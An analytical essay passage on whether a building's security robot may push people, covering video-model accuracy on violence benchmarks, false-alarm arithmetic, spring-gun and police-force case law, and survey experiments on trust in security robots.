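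Models do much worse when they have to work out who is doing what to whom. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 model set-ups with multiple-choice questions about 2,683 short clips. The set-ups averaged 44 per cent on questions about a single fact, such as who the victim was, and 27 per cent on questions about the whole event. The best set-up scored 47 per cent overall, while a group of 34 people who answered a sample of the questions scored 83.5 per cent.

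The kind of mistake matters even more in the lobby. On average, the models labelled 37 per cent of victims and 32 per cent of bystanders as aggressors. If those rates held there, the robot would target the resident in more than a third of real attacks. The rates would probably be somewhat different, because Baker and colleagues chose wrong answers that were meant to be tempting. Most of the models they tested were also small, and the best systems at the end of 2026 are considerably stronger than GPT 5.1, which scored 41 per cent. Telling models to work out each person's role before answering raised the average score of six of them from 42.5 to 45.3 per cent.

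A robot would see less than a fixed camera does, because it moves and people block its view. For *EgoSafe*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) staged 250 scenes, including thefts and fights, and filmed them with a phone from the point of view of someone present. They asked models to infer what had happened out of sight and how the event ended. People scored 89.9 out of 100 for reasoning, GPT-5 74.6, and the best open model 52.9. GPT-5 also graded the models' answers, which may have inflated its own score. The best open model scored 68 on clean video but 49 in very low light and 48 when the camera shook, and a robot hurrying across a dim lobby would face both conditions.

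Models also err in different directions. Baker and colleagues asked four of the stronger ones to describe how people were behaving in clips without aggression, and most were right only about 60 per cent of the time or less, because they tended to report aggression that wasn't there. In *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025), by contrast, models tended to call a video normal when they were uncertain. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) found that models which did well on one collection of videos did worse on another. The association can therefore infer rather little about how a model would perform in its own lobby from its accuracy on somebody else's videos.

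Knowing the rules is a separate skill from seeing what is going on. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (2026) built test scenarios from more than 8,000 Korean police manuals and found that commercial language models consistently fell short on tasks that needed exact facts and procedures. This hardly matters if the robot's rule is simple and explicit, but it would matter if the rule were "use reasonable force".

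### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Even a robot far more accurate than these tests could demonstrate might be wrong nearly every time it used force. Imagine that it observes a million encounters between people, of which 20 are real attacks. It recognises 95 per cent of the attacks, and mistakes only 0.1 per cent of the harmless encounters for attacks:

- Correct interventions: 20 × 0.95 = 19
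- Mistaken interventions: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of interventions that are correct: 19 ÷ 1,019 ≈ 1.9 per cent

The robot correctly judges 99.9 per cent of harmless encounters, yet more than 98 per cent of the people it pushes have done nothing wrong. In a building with 500 encounters a day, it would push an innocent person roughly every other day.

Better detection of attacks would barely help, since a robot that missed none would make only one more correct intervention. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For most interventions to be correct, the robot could mistake no more than about one harmless encounter in 53,000 for an attack.

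Showing that a robot is this good takes a lot of testing. By a standard rule of thumb, if it makes no false alarms in *n* harmless encounters, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Mokhtari and colleagues had 300 normal clips, so even a perfect score on them could not have shown a rate below 1 per cent. Showing a rate of one in 53,000 would take nearly 160,000 harmless encounters with no false alarms. The association could collect these in under a year by letting the robot watch the lobby with its arms switched off and record whom it would have pushed.

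Looking twice would help less than it seems, because the errors on the two looks are not independent. A robot that mistakes a cake knife for a weapon on the first look is likely to do so again on the second. If the errors were independent, the robot would make about 18 correct interventions and one mistaken one.

A different kind of evidence, such as a call for help, would be more useful. Suppose the robot may push only after someone has called for help, and one call in four comes from a real attack. Suppose also that the false-alarm rate rises to 10 per cent, because these scenes would be harder to judge than ordinary ones. Of every 100 calls, the robot would then intervene correctly in about 24 and wrongly in about 8, so roughly three-quarters of its interventions would be correct. However, it would not help a victim who was being strangled and could not call out.

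### How sure the robot should be

Whether three-quarters is good enough depends on what the robot does to people when it is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *b* the harm that force would avert if it is, and *c* the harm to an innocent person if it isn't. Because doing harm may be worse than allowing it, let *w* be the extra weight on harm to an innocent person. The robot should act only if the expected benefit is greater than the weighted expected cost:

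*p* · *b* > (1 − *p*) · *w* · *c*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *w* · *c* / (*b* + *w* · *c*)

If *b* = 10, *c* = 2 and *w* = 5, then *w* · *c* = 10 and the threshold is 10/20, or 0.5. The robot that waits for a call for help meets this threshold, while the robot that is right 1.9 per cent of the time falls far below it.

Milder force lowers the threshold because it does less harm when the robot is wrong. The values below are only illustrative, with *w* = 5 throughout:

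| Response | Harm averted (*b*) | Harm to an innocent person (*c*) | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether everything is all right | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| Block | 6 | 0.5 | 29% |
| Push | 10 | 2 | 50% |
| Break a bone | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Kill | 10 | 50 | 96% |

On these figures, a robot prone to false alarms could still do some good by asking people whether they need help. Their answers would also give it better evidence about whether to do more.

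The table compares each response with doing nothing, but a robot that can push can usually block as well. Pushing averts 4 more units of harm than blocking but does 1.5 more units of harm to an innocent person, so it is better only if *p* · 4 > (1 − *p*) · 5 · 1.5, that is, if *p* exceeds about 65 per cent. Having a milder option raises the threshold for using the harsher one, much as the necessity condition would suggest. Breaking a bone averts no more harm here than pushing does, so the robot should never choose it when a push would work.

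The formula assumes that all harms can be measured on one scale. It gives no weight to harm to a real attacker, so the association would still need a separate limit on proportionality. It also omits the possibility that the attack is real but the robot pushes the victim, and Baker and colleagues' results suggest that this possibility is serious. Finally, it adds harms together without regard to who suffers them, so it cannot show whether the risk to riders is fair.

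It also needs an accurate value of *p*, and models are often badly overconfident. Chen and colleagues measured the average gap between how confident a model was and how often it was right. The gap was 28.5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 92 for the worst open model, compared with about 20 for people.

A model whose confidence matches its accuracy in testing can still overestimate the chance of an attack in the lobby if attacks were more common in the test. Suppose half the test videos showed attacks, and the model correctly reports a 95 per cent chance of attack for a certain kind of scene. In a lobby where one encounter in 50,000 is an attack, the same evidence would justify a probability of only about one in 2,600. Some test collections contain an even larger share of attacks. In the one that Baker and colleagues used, 83 per cent of the clips showed attacks.

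*w* expresses how much worse the association thinks it is to injure an innocent person than to leave a victim unprotected, so no test can supply it. Choosing it in March would at least make that judgement explicit. The city robot pushed most people only at 95 per cent certainty, but needed only 50 per cent for people who looked homeless. If *b* = 10 and *c* = 2 for everyone, those thresholds imply a *w* of 95 for most people and 5 for people who looked homeless. The city would be giving a mistaken push one-nineteenth of the weight when the person pushed looked homeless.

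## How the law treats automatic devices that injure people

If the robot shoves a delivery rider by mistake, the association may have to defend itself in court. The closest precedents concern spring guns, which fire when someone treads on a wire or opens a door. A person who sets one decides in advance to use force on someone they have not yet met, as the association does in March. Judges have been ruling on such decisions for two centuries. Nearly all the cases are about protecting property, so they are a better guide to how the law treats delegating force to a device than to how much force someone may use to save a life.

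### Spring guns in England

In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man went to gather nuts in someone else's wood, knowing that the owner had hidden spring guns there. He stepped on a wire and a gun wounded him severely. The judges agreed that the owner could not lawfully have shot him in person, but they refused him damages because he had known about the guns. One judge, Holroyd, reasoned that the trespasser had fired the gun himself, as quoted in the Supreme Court of Connecticut's *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840). His reasoning is close to Nino's argument that a thief causes his own death. Another judge, Best, worried that landowners who could not protect their game would leave the countryside, depriving the poor of their help and the government of unpaid magistrates.

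Holroyd added that the injury might have counted as the owner's act if the owner had been there and able to prevent it. An owner was therefore less likely to be held liable if he set the gun and went away. By the same reasoning, the association would be less likely to be held liable if no guard watched the robot. Alexander noticed this perverse incentive in his example of the moat.

The decision caused such a protest that Parliament overturned it seven years later, according to *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926). Its 1827 Act made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to kill or seriously injure a trespasser, except in a dwelling house at night to protect the house.

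Charles Tennyson, who moved the spring gun bill in the UK House of Commons on 23 March 1827, spoke of a multitude of dreadful accidents but could not point to one case in which a gun had done what its owner wanted. In the Lords debate of 4 April 1827, a speaker mentioned a gamekeeper who had just been shot by his own spring gun. An opponent of the bill argued in another parliamentary debate that the guns were there to deter theft, and that hitting an innocent man did this as well as hitting a guilty one. He may have been right about deterrence, but by that argument the association would have no reason to care whether the person its robot pushed was guilty or innocent.

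Lord Althorp proposed a better test in a UK House of Commons debate on 17 May 1827. He would allow a spring gun only where a man would be justified in firing by hand.

The next important case, *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), concerned a shooting that happened before the Act. After thieves took flowers and roots from his walled garden, the owner set a spring gun there without putting up a notice. It shot a young man who had climbed in to fetch a stray peafowl. The young man won, but the judges gave different reasons. Best, who had also decided *Ilott*, stressed the missing notice, because a hidden gun can injure trespassers but cannot deter them. Burrough said that nobody may do indirectly what the law forbids him to do directly, which would rule out the gun even with a notice.

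### Spring guns in America

American courts have mostly agreed with Burrough. In the Connecticut case, a landowner gave another man notice and then put out poisoned meal for his trespassing fowls. The Supreme Court of Connecticut thought the notice was adequate but still held the landowner responsible. It reasoned that if an owner announces that he will stand in his field at a certain time and shoot anyone who enters, the announcement does not make the shooting lawful. The court saw no difference if he leaves a wire-triggered gun there instead, because in both cases he intends to injure someone who intends only to trespass. The court also objected that a spring gun kills "without the interposition of any intelligent being", so it endangers a wandering madman as much as a poacher.

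The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that people had been breaking into for ten years. They boarded up the windows and put up "no trespass" signs, then wired a shotgun to a bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, but lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning about the gun. When Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, the gun shot away much of his lower leg, including part of the bone. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 to punish the Brineys.

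The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the verdict. Owners may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure, and using a machine does not entitle them to use more. The court quoted a leading summary of American law, which adds that giving notice does not entitle them to either. The trial judge had allowed an exception for intruders who commit violent felonies or endanger human life. One judge dissented because the jury had not been asked whether the Brineys meant to injure anyone or only to scare them. The association could hardly raise that defence, since under its rule the robot is supposed to push people.

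*People v. Ceballos* (1974) was a criminal case decided by the Supreme Court of California. After someone tried to force open his garage door, Don Ceballos mounted a loaded pistol inside and wired it to fire when the door opened. Two unarmed boys came back while he was out, and the pistol shot one of them, a sixteen-year-old, in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon. On appeal, he argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar himself, so he could also set up a pistol to do it in his absence.

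Other American courts had accepted that principle, but the Supreme Court of California refused to apply it in criminal cases. Whether a trap gun hits a murderer or a child is a matter of luck, so if the owner's guilt depended on whom it hit, he could not know when he set it whether he was committing a crime. The court added that Ceballos would have lost even under that principle, because a burglary of an empty house threatened nobody's life.

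It also gave a reason that is relevant to robots: a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, but deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion". They endanger children, firefighters and police officers as well as burglars. In a Virginia case that the Iowa court cites, a spring gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop.

#### Watchmen and wires

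The law excuses some mistaken shootings by a person that it would not excuse if a device had fired. Bohlen and Burns explain that an owner owes nothing if his watchman shoots a harmless visitor whom the watchman honestly and reasonably mistook for a dangerous burglar. If a spring gun shot the same visitor in the same suspicious circumstances, the owner would be responsible, as a South Carolina court held in *State v. Green* (1921). Someone who pleads a reasonable mistake must actually have believed that he was in danger. This requirement protects innocent people, because a person on the spot may see through misleading appearances. A spring gun has no beliefs, so nobody can plead reasonable mistake when it shoots a harmless visitor.

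If courts treated the robot like a spring gun, the association would have to compensate every rider the robot shoved, even if the mistake looked reasonable on the recording. The rider might get nothing if courts treated it like a watchman. The spring-gun rule seems fairer, because the riders bear this risk mainly for the residents' benefit. It would also close much of the responsibility gap, at least for compensation. Judges in the spring-gun cases readily held whoever had set the gun responsible.

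Bohlen and Burns suggest one argument for leniency. A man who fires carefully at a murderous attacker is normally not liable to a passer-by who appears unexpectedly and is hit. They think courts could treat a spring gun in an occupied house the same way if it was set only when innocent visitors were very unlikely, though they found no decision that did so. This argument would not help the association much, because nearly everyone who enters the lobby is innocent.

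### The Model Penal Code

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, has a rule for protective devices. Section 3.06(5) allows people to use a device to protect property only if it meets three requirements, which partly resemble the three-part claim about transparency, context sensitivity and endorsement:

- **No substantial risk of death or serious injury.** The device must not be designed to cause such harm, and the user must not know that it creates a substantial risk of it. The three-part claim has no such limit. A spring gun would fail this test even if the whole town had read about it and voted for it. A robot that pushes people would usually pass, but perhaps not if the association knew that many visitors were frail and the floor was marble.
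- **Reasonableness.** Using the device must be reasonable in the circumstances as the user believes them to be. This resembles context sensitivity, but it concerns the user's choice of device and not how the device responds to each person. A barbed-wire fence can be reasonable even though it scratches burglars and children alike.
- **Custom or notice.** Either people customarily use such devices for this purpose, or the user takes reasonable care to tell probable intruders about it. Notice is one kind of transparency, and custom is a little like endorsement. But the Code requires only one of them, and people can be used to something they have never approved of.

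Bohlen and Burns explain why custom can replace notice. A trespasser at night may not see the broken glass on top of a wall, but he knows that walls often have it. An owner who deliberately keeps an unusual device secret probably wants to hurt people as well as keep them out. Defensive robots are not yet customary, so the association would need its sign.

They also point out that fences with spikes or barbed wire may lawfully injure harmless trespassers, even though the owner could not lawfully injure them in person. The law therefore partly supports the weaker version of Alexander's argument, that a warned wrongdoer must put up with slightly more harm. But the extra harm has to be small, and owners have no other practical way to guard a long boundary.

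Section 3.06(5) does not require a vote, an explanation after each use of force, or public records. It also covers only the protection of property. Protecting the resident from a knife falls under the Code's rules on defending other people, which depend on whether the person using force believes it is necessary. In November, the association's members are asleep and so have no beliefs about the man with the knife.

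### Would a more discerning device be lawful?

*The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) applies *Katko* to modern machines. Some of the objections to spring guns would not apply to a good robot. Bohlen and Burns list three things an owner can do that a device cannot: tell lawful visitors from intruders, choose the right amount of force, and give a warning. A robot can speak a warning and vary how hard it pushes. Telling visitors from intruders is harder, and a robot that did it no better than the video models tested by Baker and colleagues would not be much better than a spring gun's tripwire.

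The Californian objection about luck would also be weaker. If the association had run the robot for a year with its arms switched off, it would know roughly how often the robot was wrong. A court could then decide whether that error rate was acceptable for the force involved. The court would be judging the association's decision in March, so the association's guilt would not depend on who entered in November.

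Under *Katko*, using a robot to shoot thieves would be unlawful even if it recognised them perfectly. The Brineys' gun hit exactly the kind of person they had set it for, and they still lost because the law values human safety above property. But if, as Burrough's principle suggests, the association may do through a machine whatever a neighbour could do in person, a necessary and proportionate push to save the resident should be lawful. Such a push also fits the exception in *Katko* for threats to human life.

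It is less clear how courts would apply the requirement of an actual belief. They could treat the robot's estimate that an attack is under way as a kind of belief, or they could look to the requirement's purpose. If that purpose is to give innocent people a chance that someone will notice they are innocent, a robot that keeps checking and stops when the evidence changes gives them some of that protection. A court that agreed with Connecticut about the need for an "intelligent being" might require more, for much the same reasons as Eggert.

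Mercy is a separate problem from discretion. A person needed only discretion to notice that Stephen was an unarmed boy, but a merciful person might hold back even when entitled to use force. A robot whose rule requires it to push every liable attacker cannot do this, although the association could write a gentler rule.

### Police robots

If the police owned the robot, they would also have to comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), an officer shot a fifteen-year-old who was climbing a fence to escape after a burglary, even though the officer was fairly sure the boy was unarmed. The Supreme Court held that police may use deadly force to prevent an escape only when it is necessary and they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. Police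 should also give a warning where feasible.

*Graham v. Connor* (1989) covers police force more generally. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed orange juice to stop an insulin reaction, hurried into a shop, saw the queue and hurried out again. An officer thought this suspicious and stopped him. Other officers handcuffed Graham and ignored his explanation, and he suffered a broken foot. The Supreme Court held that force must be objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. Courts should consider how serious the suspected crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat, and whether he is resisting or fleeing. They should also allow for the split-second decisions officers often have to make.

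The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, notes that it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer kills with a gun or a remotely controlled robot. This principle is easy to apply when an officer decides to use force. If the robot decides, a court would have to choose whether to assess the conduct of the robot, the officer who switched it on, or the department that wrote its rule.

*Graham* may be easier for a machine to satisfy than the law on spring guns, because under *Graham* the force only has to be reasonable, whatever the officer's motives. But its allowance for split-second decisions makes little sense for a rule that designers had months to write. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* similarly argues that automation would undermine the assumption that police have a special skill to which judges should defer.

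#### Asaro's argument

Asaro (2016) argues in a conference draft, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, that machines cannot meet the legal standards for police force. He considers American law too permissive and starts from United Nations principles. He reads them as allowing force only if it is proportionate, aimed at the right person and necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury, and only if someone is accountable for it. He published a paper on the same subject that year, *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*.

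Asaro argues that a threat involves an intention, and that recognising an intention requires understanding both the person and the situation. Almost anything can be a weapon, including a walking stick, though most walking sticks are never used as one. A deaf man may ignore a shouted order because he cannot hear it. Proportionality requires judging how much different harms matter, which Asaro doubts a machine can do. People also cannot hold the machine itself accountable.

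In 2016 he thought it was nearly impossible for any foreseeable machine to pick out threatening movements. Recent video tests have made that prediction partly outdated. Many of his examples are mistakes by human officers, which show that the task is hard but not that machines would do it worse.

His argument about whose judgement the robot should copy doesn't depend on the state of the technology. After Los Angeles police beat Rodney King in 1991, experts at the officers' trial went through the video frame by frame. When King's ankle moved as an officer struck him, they interpreted it as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. Designers who trained a robot on such experts' opinions would give it a very different idea of a threat than if they used the opinions of the people it was going to police, and they couldn't decide which to use by collecting more data.

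Asaro also contrasts force with traffic cameras. A camera cannot detect that a speeding driver is taking a woman in labour to hospital, but the driver can explain this later and have the fine cancelled, whereas a killing cannot be reversed. Like the responsibility objection, this is a stronger argument against letting robots kill people than against letting robots push them. Asaro goes too far when he says the law clearly requires a human to make these decisions. The court in *Graham* assumed a human officer, but it had no reason to consider anything else.

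### Fighting back against a robot

The law also protects people who misread a robot. Zhu and colleagues imagine a woman walking home alone at night with a robot behind her. It keeps a polite distance, then speeds up to overtake her. If she thinks it is stalking her and smashes it, she may have a good defence, because a reasonable mistake is enough. Her history, such as past violence against her, can also count.

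Zhu and colleagues think this defence should be easier to establish against a robot than against a person. People usually know what another person means by stepping back, but they have no such shared understanding of robots. Programming robots to behave like people may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which people found robots more trustworthy when they approached quickly, but humans more trustworthy when they approached slowly.

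A rider in the lobby might see the robot rushing towards him and hit it with his helmet, not realising that it was heading for a man behind him. A neighbour who steps out of the lift and finds the robot pinning someone to the wall might reasonably try to pull it off. Neither is attacking a person, but a robot trained to detect violence could easily classify them as attackers. If it then pushed the rider and he fought back harder, his resistance would look like further evidence that he was an attacker. Asaro fears that police robots could similarly provoke the violence they predict. The association should therefore have the robot back away from anyone who is hitting only the robot, unless the resident still needs its protection.

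The sign at the entrance could make such fights more likely, because a rider who has read that the robot may push people has better reason to fear it when it approaches.

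## Experiments on people's reactions to robots that use force

Few people have seen a robot use force, so researchers have shown people animations and staged videos of it and asked for ratings. In other experiments, people made decisions about threats with advice from a robot. Those who rated the use of force were watching it happen to someone else, so their answers are a better guide to how residents might react to the association's proposal in March than to how a delivery rider would react to being shoved in November.

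### Defending a victim

One group of researchers has studied something close to the lobby case. They first published a short plan, *Robot, Don't Hurt Me, No More*, in the *HRI '22* conference proceedings. They expected acceptance to depend on who was attacking and defending, how much force the defender used, and what people thought was at risk. *Robot Self-defense* (Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues, 2022) then reported a survey in Japan, which Cooney and colleagues extended to the United States. The comparison of the two countries reuses the Japanese answers, so the papers amount to one experiment with two samples.

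Participants watched eight animations in random order, each eight seconds long. In every one, an attacker sets upon a victim, and a defender arrives and stops the attack. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they could accept what the defender did. The analysis covers 299 people in Japan and 249 in the United States. The table ranks the animations by their ratings in Japan:

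| Attack | Defence | Rank in Japan | Country with the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human uses lethal force | Humanoid robot disarms him | 1 | Japan |
| Human uses lethal force | Humanoid robot pushes him | 2 | Japan |
| Humanoid robot pushes | Human pushes it | 3 (tied) | No clear difference |
| Humanoid robot pushes | Another humanoid robot pushes it | 3 (tied) | No clear difference |
| Human pushes | Human pushes him | 5 | United States |
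| Human pushes | Humanoid robot pushes him | 6 | United States |
| Human uses lethal force | Humanoid robot uses a firearm | 7 | United States |
| Human pushes | Self-driving car pushes him | 8 | United States |

People were fairly tolerant overall. Only the Japanese participants' average rating of the car fell below the neutral point, so people did not generally reject even the robot with a firearm.

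The Japanese participants' ratings roughly follow the ordinary principles of defence. They rated a push by the robot as more acceptable against a lethal attack than against a push, as proportionality would suggest. They rated disarming a lethal attacker as more acceptable than pushing him, and shooting him as much less acceptable than either. The Americans' ratings were closer together. They rated the car below every defence except the firearm, and the firearm below pushing or disarming the lethal attacker. Their other ratings did not differ clearly.

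The order of the animations may have made the firearm look worse. About two in three participants would already have watched a robot stop the same lethal attack by pushing or disarming the attacker, so they had good reason to think shooting was unnecessary. They might have been more tolerant of a robot that had no other way to save the victim.

The low rating for the firearm is also weak evidence that people object specifically to robots killing, because no human defender in the animations used lethal force. Participants may have disliked the shooting whoever did it. Separating these explanations would take four animations, in which a human and a robot each stop the same lethal attack, once by pushing and once by shooting. If shooting lowered the robot's rating more than the human's, people would be objecting to something about robots.

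The experiment does allow a fair comparison between humans and robots for pushing. When the attacker was human, Japanese participants preferred a human defender, but Americans showed no clear preference. When the attacker was a robot, neither group clearly preferred a human defender. These results bear on Sparrow's weaker objection, that the disrespect in robotic force depends largely on convention. If Americans shared a strong convention that being pushed by a robot is degrading, they would probably have rated the robot defender lower. But the question described the defender as coming to the victim's aid, which draws attention away from what anyone owes the attacker.

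The car's low rating is harder to interpret. Cooney and colleagues count its action as the same non-lethal push, but people know that cars can kill. Participants may have rated it low because they thought it used more force than the attack justified, rather than because they disliked being defended by a vehicle.

#### Differences between the samples

Cooney and colleagues expected Americans to be more accepting of robot defenders and of lethal force, because the United States has more crime and more guns. The ratings partly support this, but the two samples differed in other ways. A recruiting agency found the Japanese participants, while the Americans came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Men made up 48 per cent of the original Japanese sample and 69 per cent of the American one. Cooney and colleagues note that men tend to be more favourable to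 firearms and the use of force, so some of the difference between countries may be due to the larger share of men in the American sample.

They also removed people who left answers out or gave the same rating every time, which excluded 2 per cent of the Japanese sample and 19 per cent of the American one. This is a sensible way to catch people who click without reading, but it also removes anyone who sincerely thought that all eight defenders did the right thing, or that none did.

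#### What the animations left out

In all eight animations, it is obvious who is attacking whom, and the defender always succeeds. Participants were therefore judging a robot that had already made the six difficult judgements correctly. In the earlier example of a million encounters, this is like showing them only the lobby robot's 19 correct interventions and none of its roughly 1,000 mistakes. A participant could rate all eight animations 7 and still find the robot's full record unacceptable.

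The experiment also did not compare a robot that decides for itself with one that a person controls. Cooney and colleagues left that comparison for later work, along with the question of how people would react if a robot tried to defend someone and failed. The group's 2023 follow-up, *Trust in Robot Self-Defense*, took up both questions. According to its subtitle, people would prefer a competent, remotely operated robot that tries to help.

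Cooney and colleagues review research that suggests why people might prefer remote operation. In one study, people said they felt more secure with a remotely operated robot, even though they acknowledged that machines can make fewer errors. In two others, children and university students thought a robot was less intelligent once they knew that someone was controlling it. The association could not infer from either reaction which arrangement would injure fewer people.

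### Guarding a checkpoint

People seem much less enthusiastic when the robot guards a place and the person it acts against may have done nothing wrong. In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) showed 200 people on Mechanical Turk a two-minute video of a real robot at a security checkpoint. The robot checks three men's badges and lets two through. The third looks confused and comes closer, apparently to scan his badge again. The robot gives a final warning, announces that it is authorized to use force and shines an intense strobe light at him. He covers his eyes and retreats. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

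Participants thought the robot moderately capable but doubted its benevolence, which covers concern for other people's welfare. On seven-point scales, women rated its ability at 4.7 on average and men at 4.3. For benevolence, the averages were only 3.1 among women and 2.6 among men.

Gallimore and colleagues also asked how much participants would like to see such a robot in eleven settings. On this scale 1 meant strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

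| Setting | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Military installation | 3.46 |
| Forward operating base | 3.24 |
| Government building | 3.06 |
| Police station | 2.89 |
| Crowd control at a military event | 2.75 |
| High-crime neighbourhood | 2.74 |
| College campus | 2.57 |
| Hospital | 2.40 |
| Crowd control at a public event | 2.36 |
| Low-crime neighbourhood | 2.19 |
| Home | 2.00 |

Only the first three settings scored above the midpoint. Homes and quiet neighbourhoods, the settings most like the association's lobby, came last. Participants may have thought, like Burri, that a machine is easier to justify where few people have a reason to be. But the instructions also told them that the armed forces already use similar lights at security gates, which could have made a military base seem the natural place for the robot.

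Accepting what a defender did for one victim is different from wanting the machine in one's home every day, so comparing these numbers with the ratings of the animations doesn't show that people changed their minds. The checkpoint robot was also protecting a secure area, and nobody was in danger. A useful experiment would show people the same robot defending the same victim, then ask whether it acted acceptably and whether they would want it in their building.

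Women trusted the robot somewhat more than men did. Gallimore and colleagues offer several explanations, including the robot's male voice and women's greater fear of crime. Another is that all three visitors in the video were men, which may have made the risk more vivid to male participants. If that is right, people trust a robot less when they can imagine being its target, and a survey of residents would overestimate the riders' trust. The differences were small, though, and the study did not test this explanation, as a version with female visitors would.

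Gallimore and colleagues surveyed onlookers so that dealing with the robot would not bias their answers. This makes sense for measuring general public opinion, but it leaves out the confused visitor, whose view matters more for judging whether the arrangement is fair. Gallimore and colleagues acknowledge that people who met the robot themselves might answer differently, but ethics committees would be wary of an experiment with a robot that could hurt participants. They point to a possible model, a study that filled a room with smoke to see whether people would trust a robot during a fake emergency.

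### What people learn about the robot

#### Its reliability and purpose

Lyons and colleagues used a similar checkpoint video in *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021). They divided 320 people among eight versions of the scenario, which combined two levels of reliability with four statements about the robot's social intent. Reliability affected both how much people trusted the robot and how trustworthy they thought it was. The stated intent also affected how trustworthy they thought it was. As before, people favoured military use over public use.

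The effect of reliability is encouraging, since a robot's error rate should affect people's trust in it. The effect of stated intent is more worrying, because a manufacturer could easily write the same statement of purpose for a good robot or a bad one. Lyons and colleagues suggest that providing information about a robot's reliability and intent may increase public acceptance. That is a good reason for the association to publish accurate information, but a less scrupulous owner could use the same finding to choose its advertising.

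Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2022), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, varied how much authority the robot had to decide for itself. Their 340 participants trusted it more when told its purpose was benevolent than when told its purpose was to protect itself. The stated purpose seemed to matter most when the robot had discretion over how to carry it out. This is reasonable, because a machine's purpose has less effect on what it does when it follows a fixed rule. If the association adopted a loose rule like "use reasonable force", residents' approval would depend more on what they believe the robot is for.

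The preference for a benevolent robot is also consistent with the moral argument against letting a robot use force only to protect itself. But the experiment measured trust, and people could distrust a self-protective robot because it sounds unpredictable.

#### Explanations of its judgements

A robot could also explain each judgement. In *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022), 118 students travelled through a simulated town ahead of a motorcade, looking for threats. At each of 24 stops, a robot partner sent its verdict, "safe" or "threat", and its reasons. Half the students received physical reasons, such as a weapon shape in an X-ray image, and the rest psychological ones, such as signs of stress in someone's face.

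Every student received an explanation, so the experiment compares two kinds of explanation and cannot show whether explaining a judgement makes people trust it more. The contrast between the two kinds was also fairly weak. When students rated how far the robot was making psychological judgements, on a scale from 1 to 5, those given psychological reasons averaged 3.24 and those given physical reasons averaged 2.81.

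The students' trust depended more clearly on whether the robot's verdict matched the scene. They trusted it most when it called a dangerous-looking street a threat or a peaceful one safe. Lin and colleagues compare them to Bayesian decision makers, who combine new evidence with what they already have reason to expect. This is sensible up to a point, because a robot that agrees with the other evidence is more likely to be right.

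But the dangerous scenes had boarded-up windows as well as angry people and suspicious packages, and a boarded-up window is little evidence that anyone nearby is about to attack. The same habit could do harm in the lobby, where a guard who already thinks a man in a hood looks like trouble will easily believe a robot that wrongly singles him out. She would then be worst at catching the mistakes that she and the robot both tend to make. Lin and colleagues balanced the sex, age and skin colour of the figures in their scenes to keep such biases out of the results, but the people in a real building will not be balanced in this way.

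Students' general attitudes to robots also predicted their trust better when the robot gave psychological reasons. A resident who dislikes robots may find "he looked angry" much less convincing than a neighbour who reads the same report. This makes it harder to judge an explanation by whether it reassures people. The association would do better to test whether an explanation helps people tell the robot's correct judgements from its mistakes, since a good explanation of a mistaken push should lower people's trust in that push.

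#### Its appearance and manner

Trust in a robot can depend on things unrelated to whether its use of force is justified. Cooney and colleagues describe a study by Weng and others of what can go wrong when a robot asks for informed consent. Participants saw no danger in a small humanoid robot standing very close to them because it looked cute, and they mostly did not question its minor deceptions. The robot could also mistake a bystander's interruption for the user's consent. If the association asked visitors to agree to the robot's rule, it should probably not have the robot ask them.

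The way a robot gives a command affects whether people comply. In an online experiment in *HRI '22*, 390 people watched videos of a robot trying to use a lift before them. When the command was spoken, people complied more with a machine-like robot than with a humanlike one. The humanlike robot did better when it displayed the command on its screen. Letting a robot use a lift first is very different from surrendering a knife, but similar experiments could show the association which kind of warning is most likely to make people stop, which acceptance ratings cannot show.

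*Rewarding Trust* (2025) examines how a security robot's ability to offer rewards affects public acceptance and trust, out of concern that public resistance can make such robots less effective. Suppose the lobby robot gave residents a coffee voucher whenever they helped it with a security check. If they then approved of it more, the association would have gained their approval with vouchers, without reducing the number of riders the robot shoved.

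*Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) examines fairness, which is central to how people respond to human authorities. It distinguishes distributive fairness, which concerns who receives the benefits and burdens, from interactional fairness, which concerns how an authority treats the people it deals with. In the lobby, a robot could easily provide the second without the first. It might apologise politely to every rider it pushed by mistake and explain clearly what happened, while still pushing riders 90 times as often as residents. Its politeness would be worth having but would not make the risk fair. The politeness might even hide the unfairness, since each rider sees only how the robot treated him and cannot compare his risk with a resident's.

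### Deferring to a robot's advice

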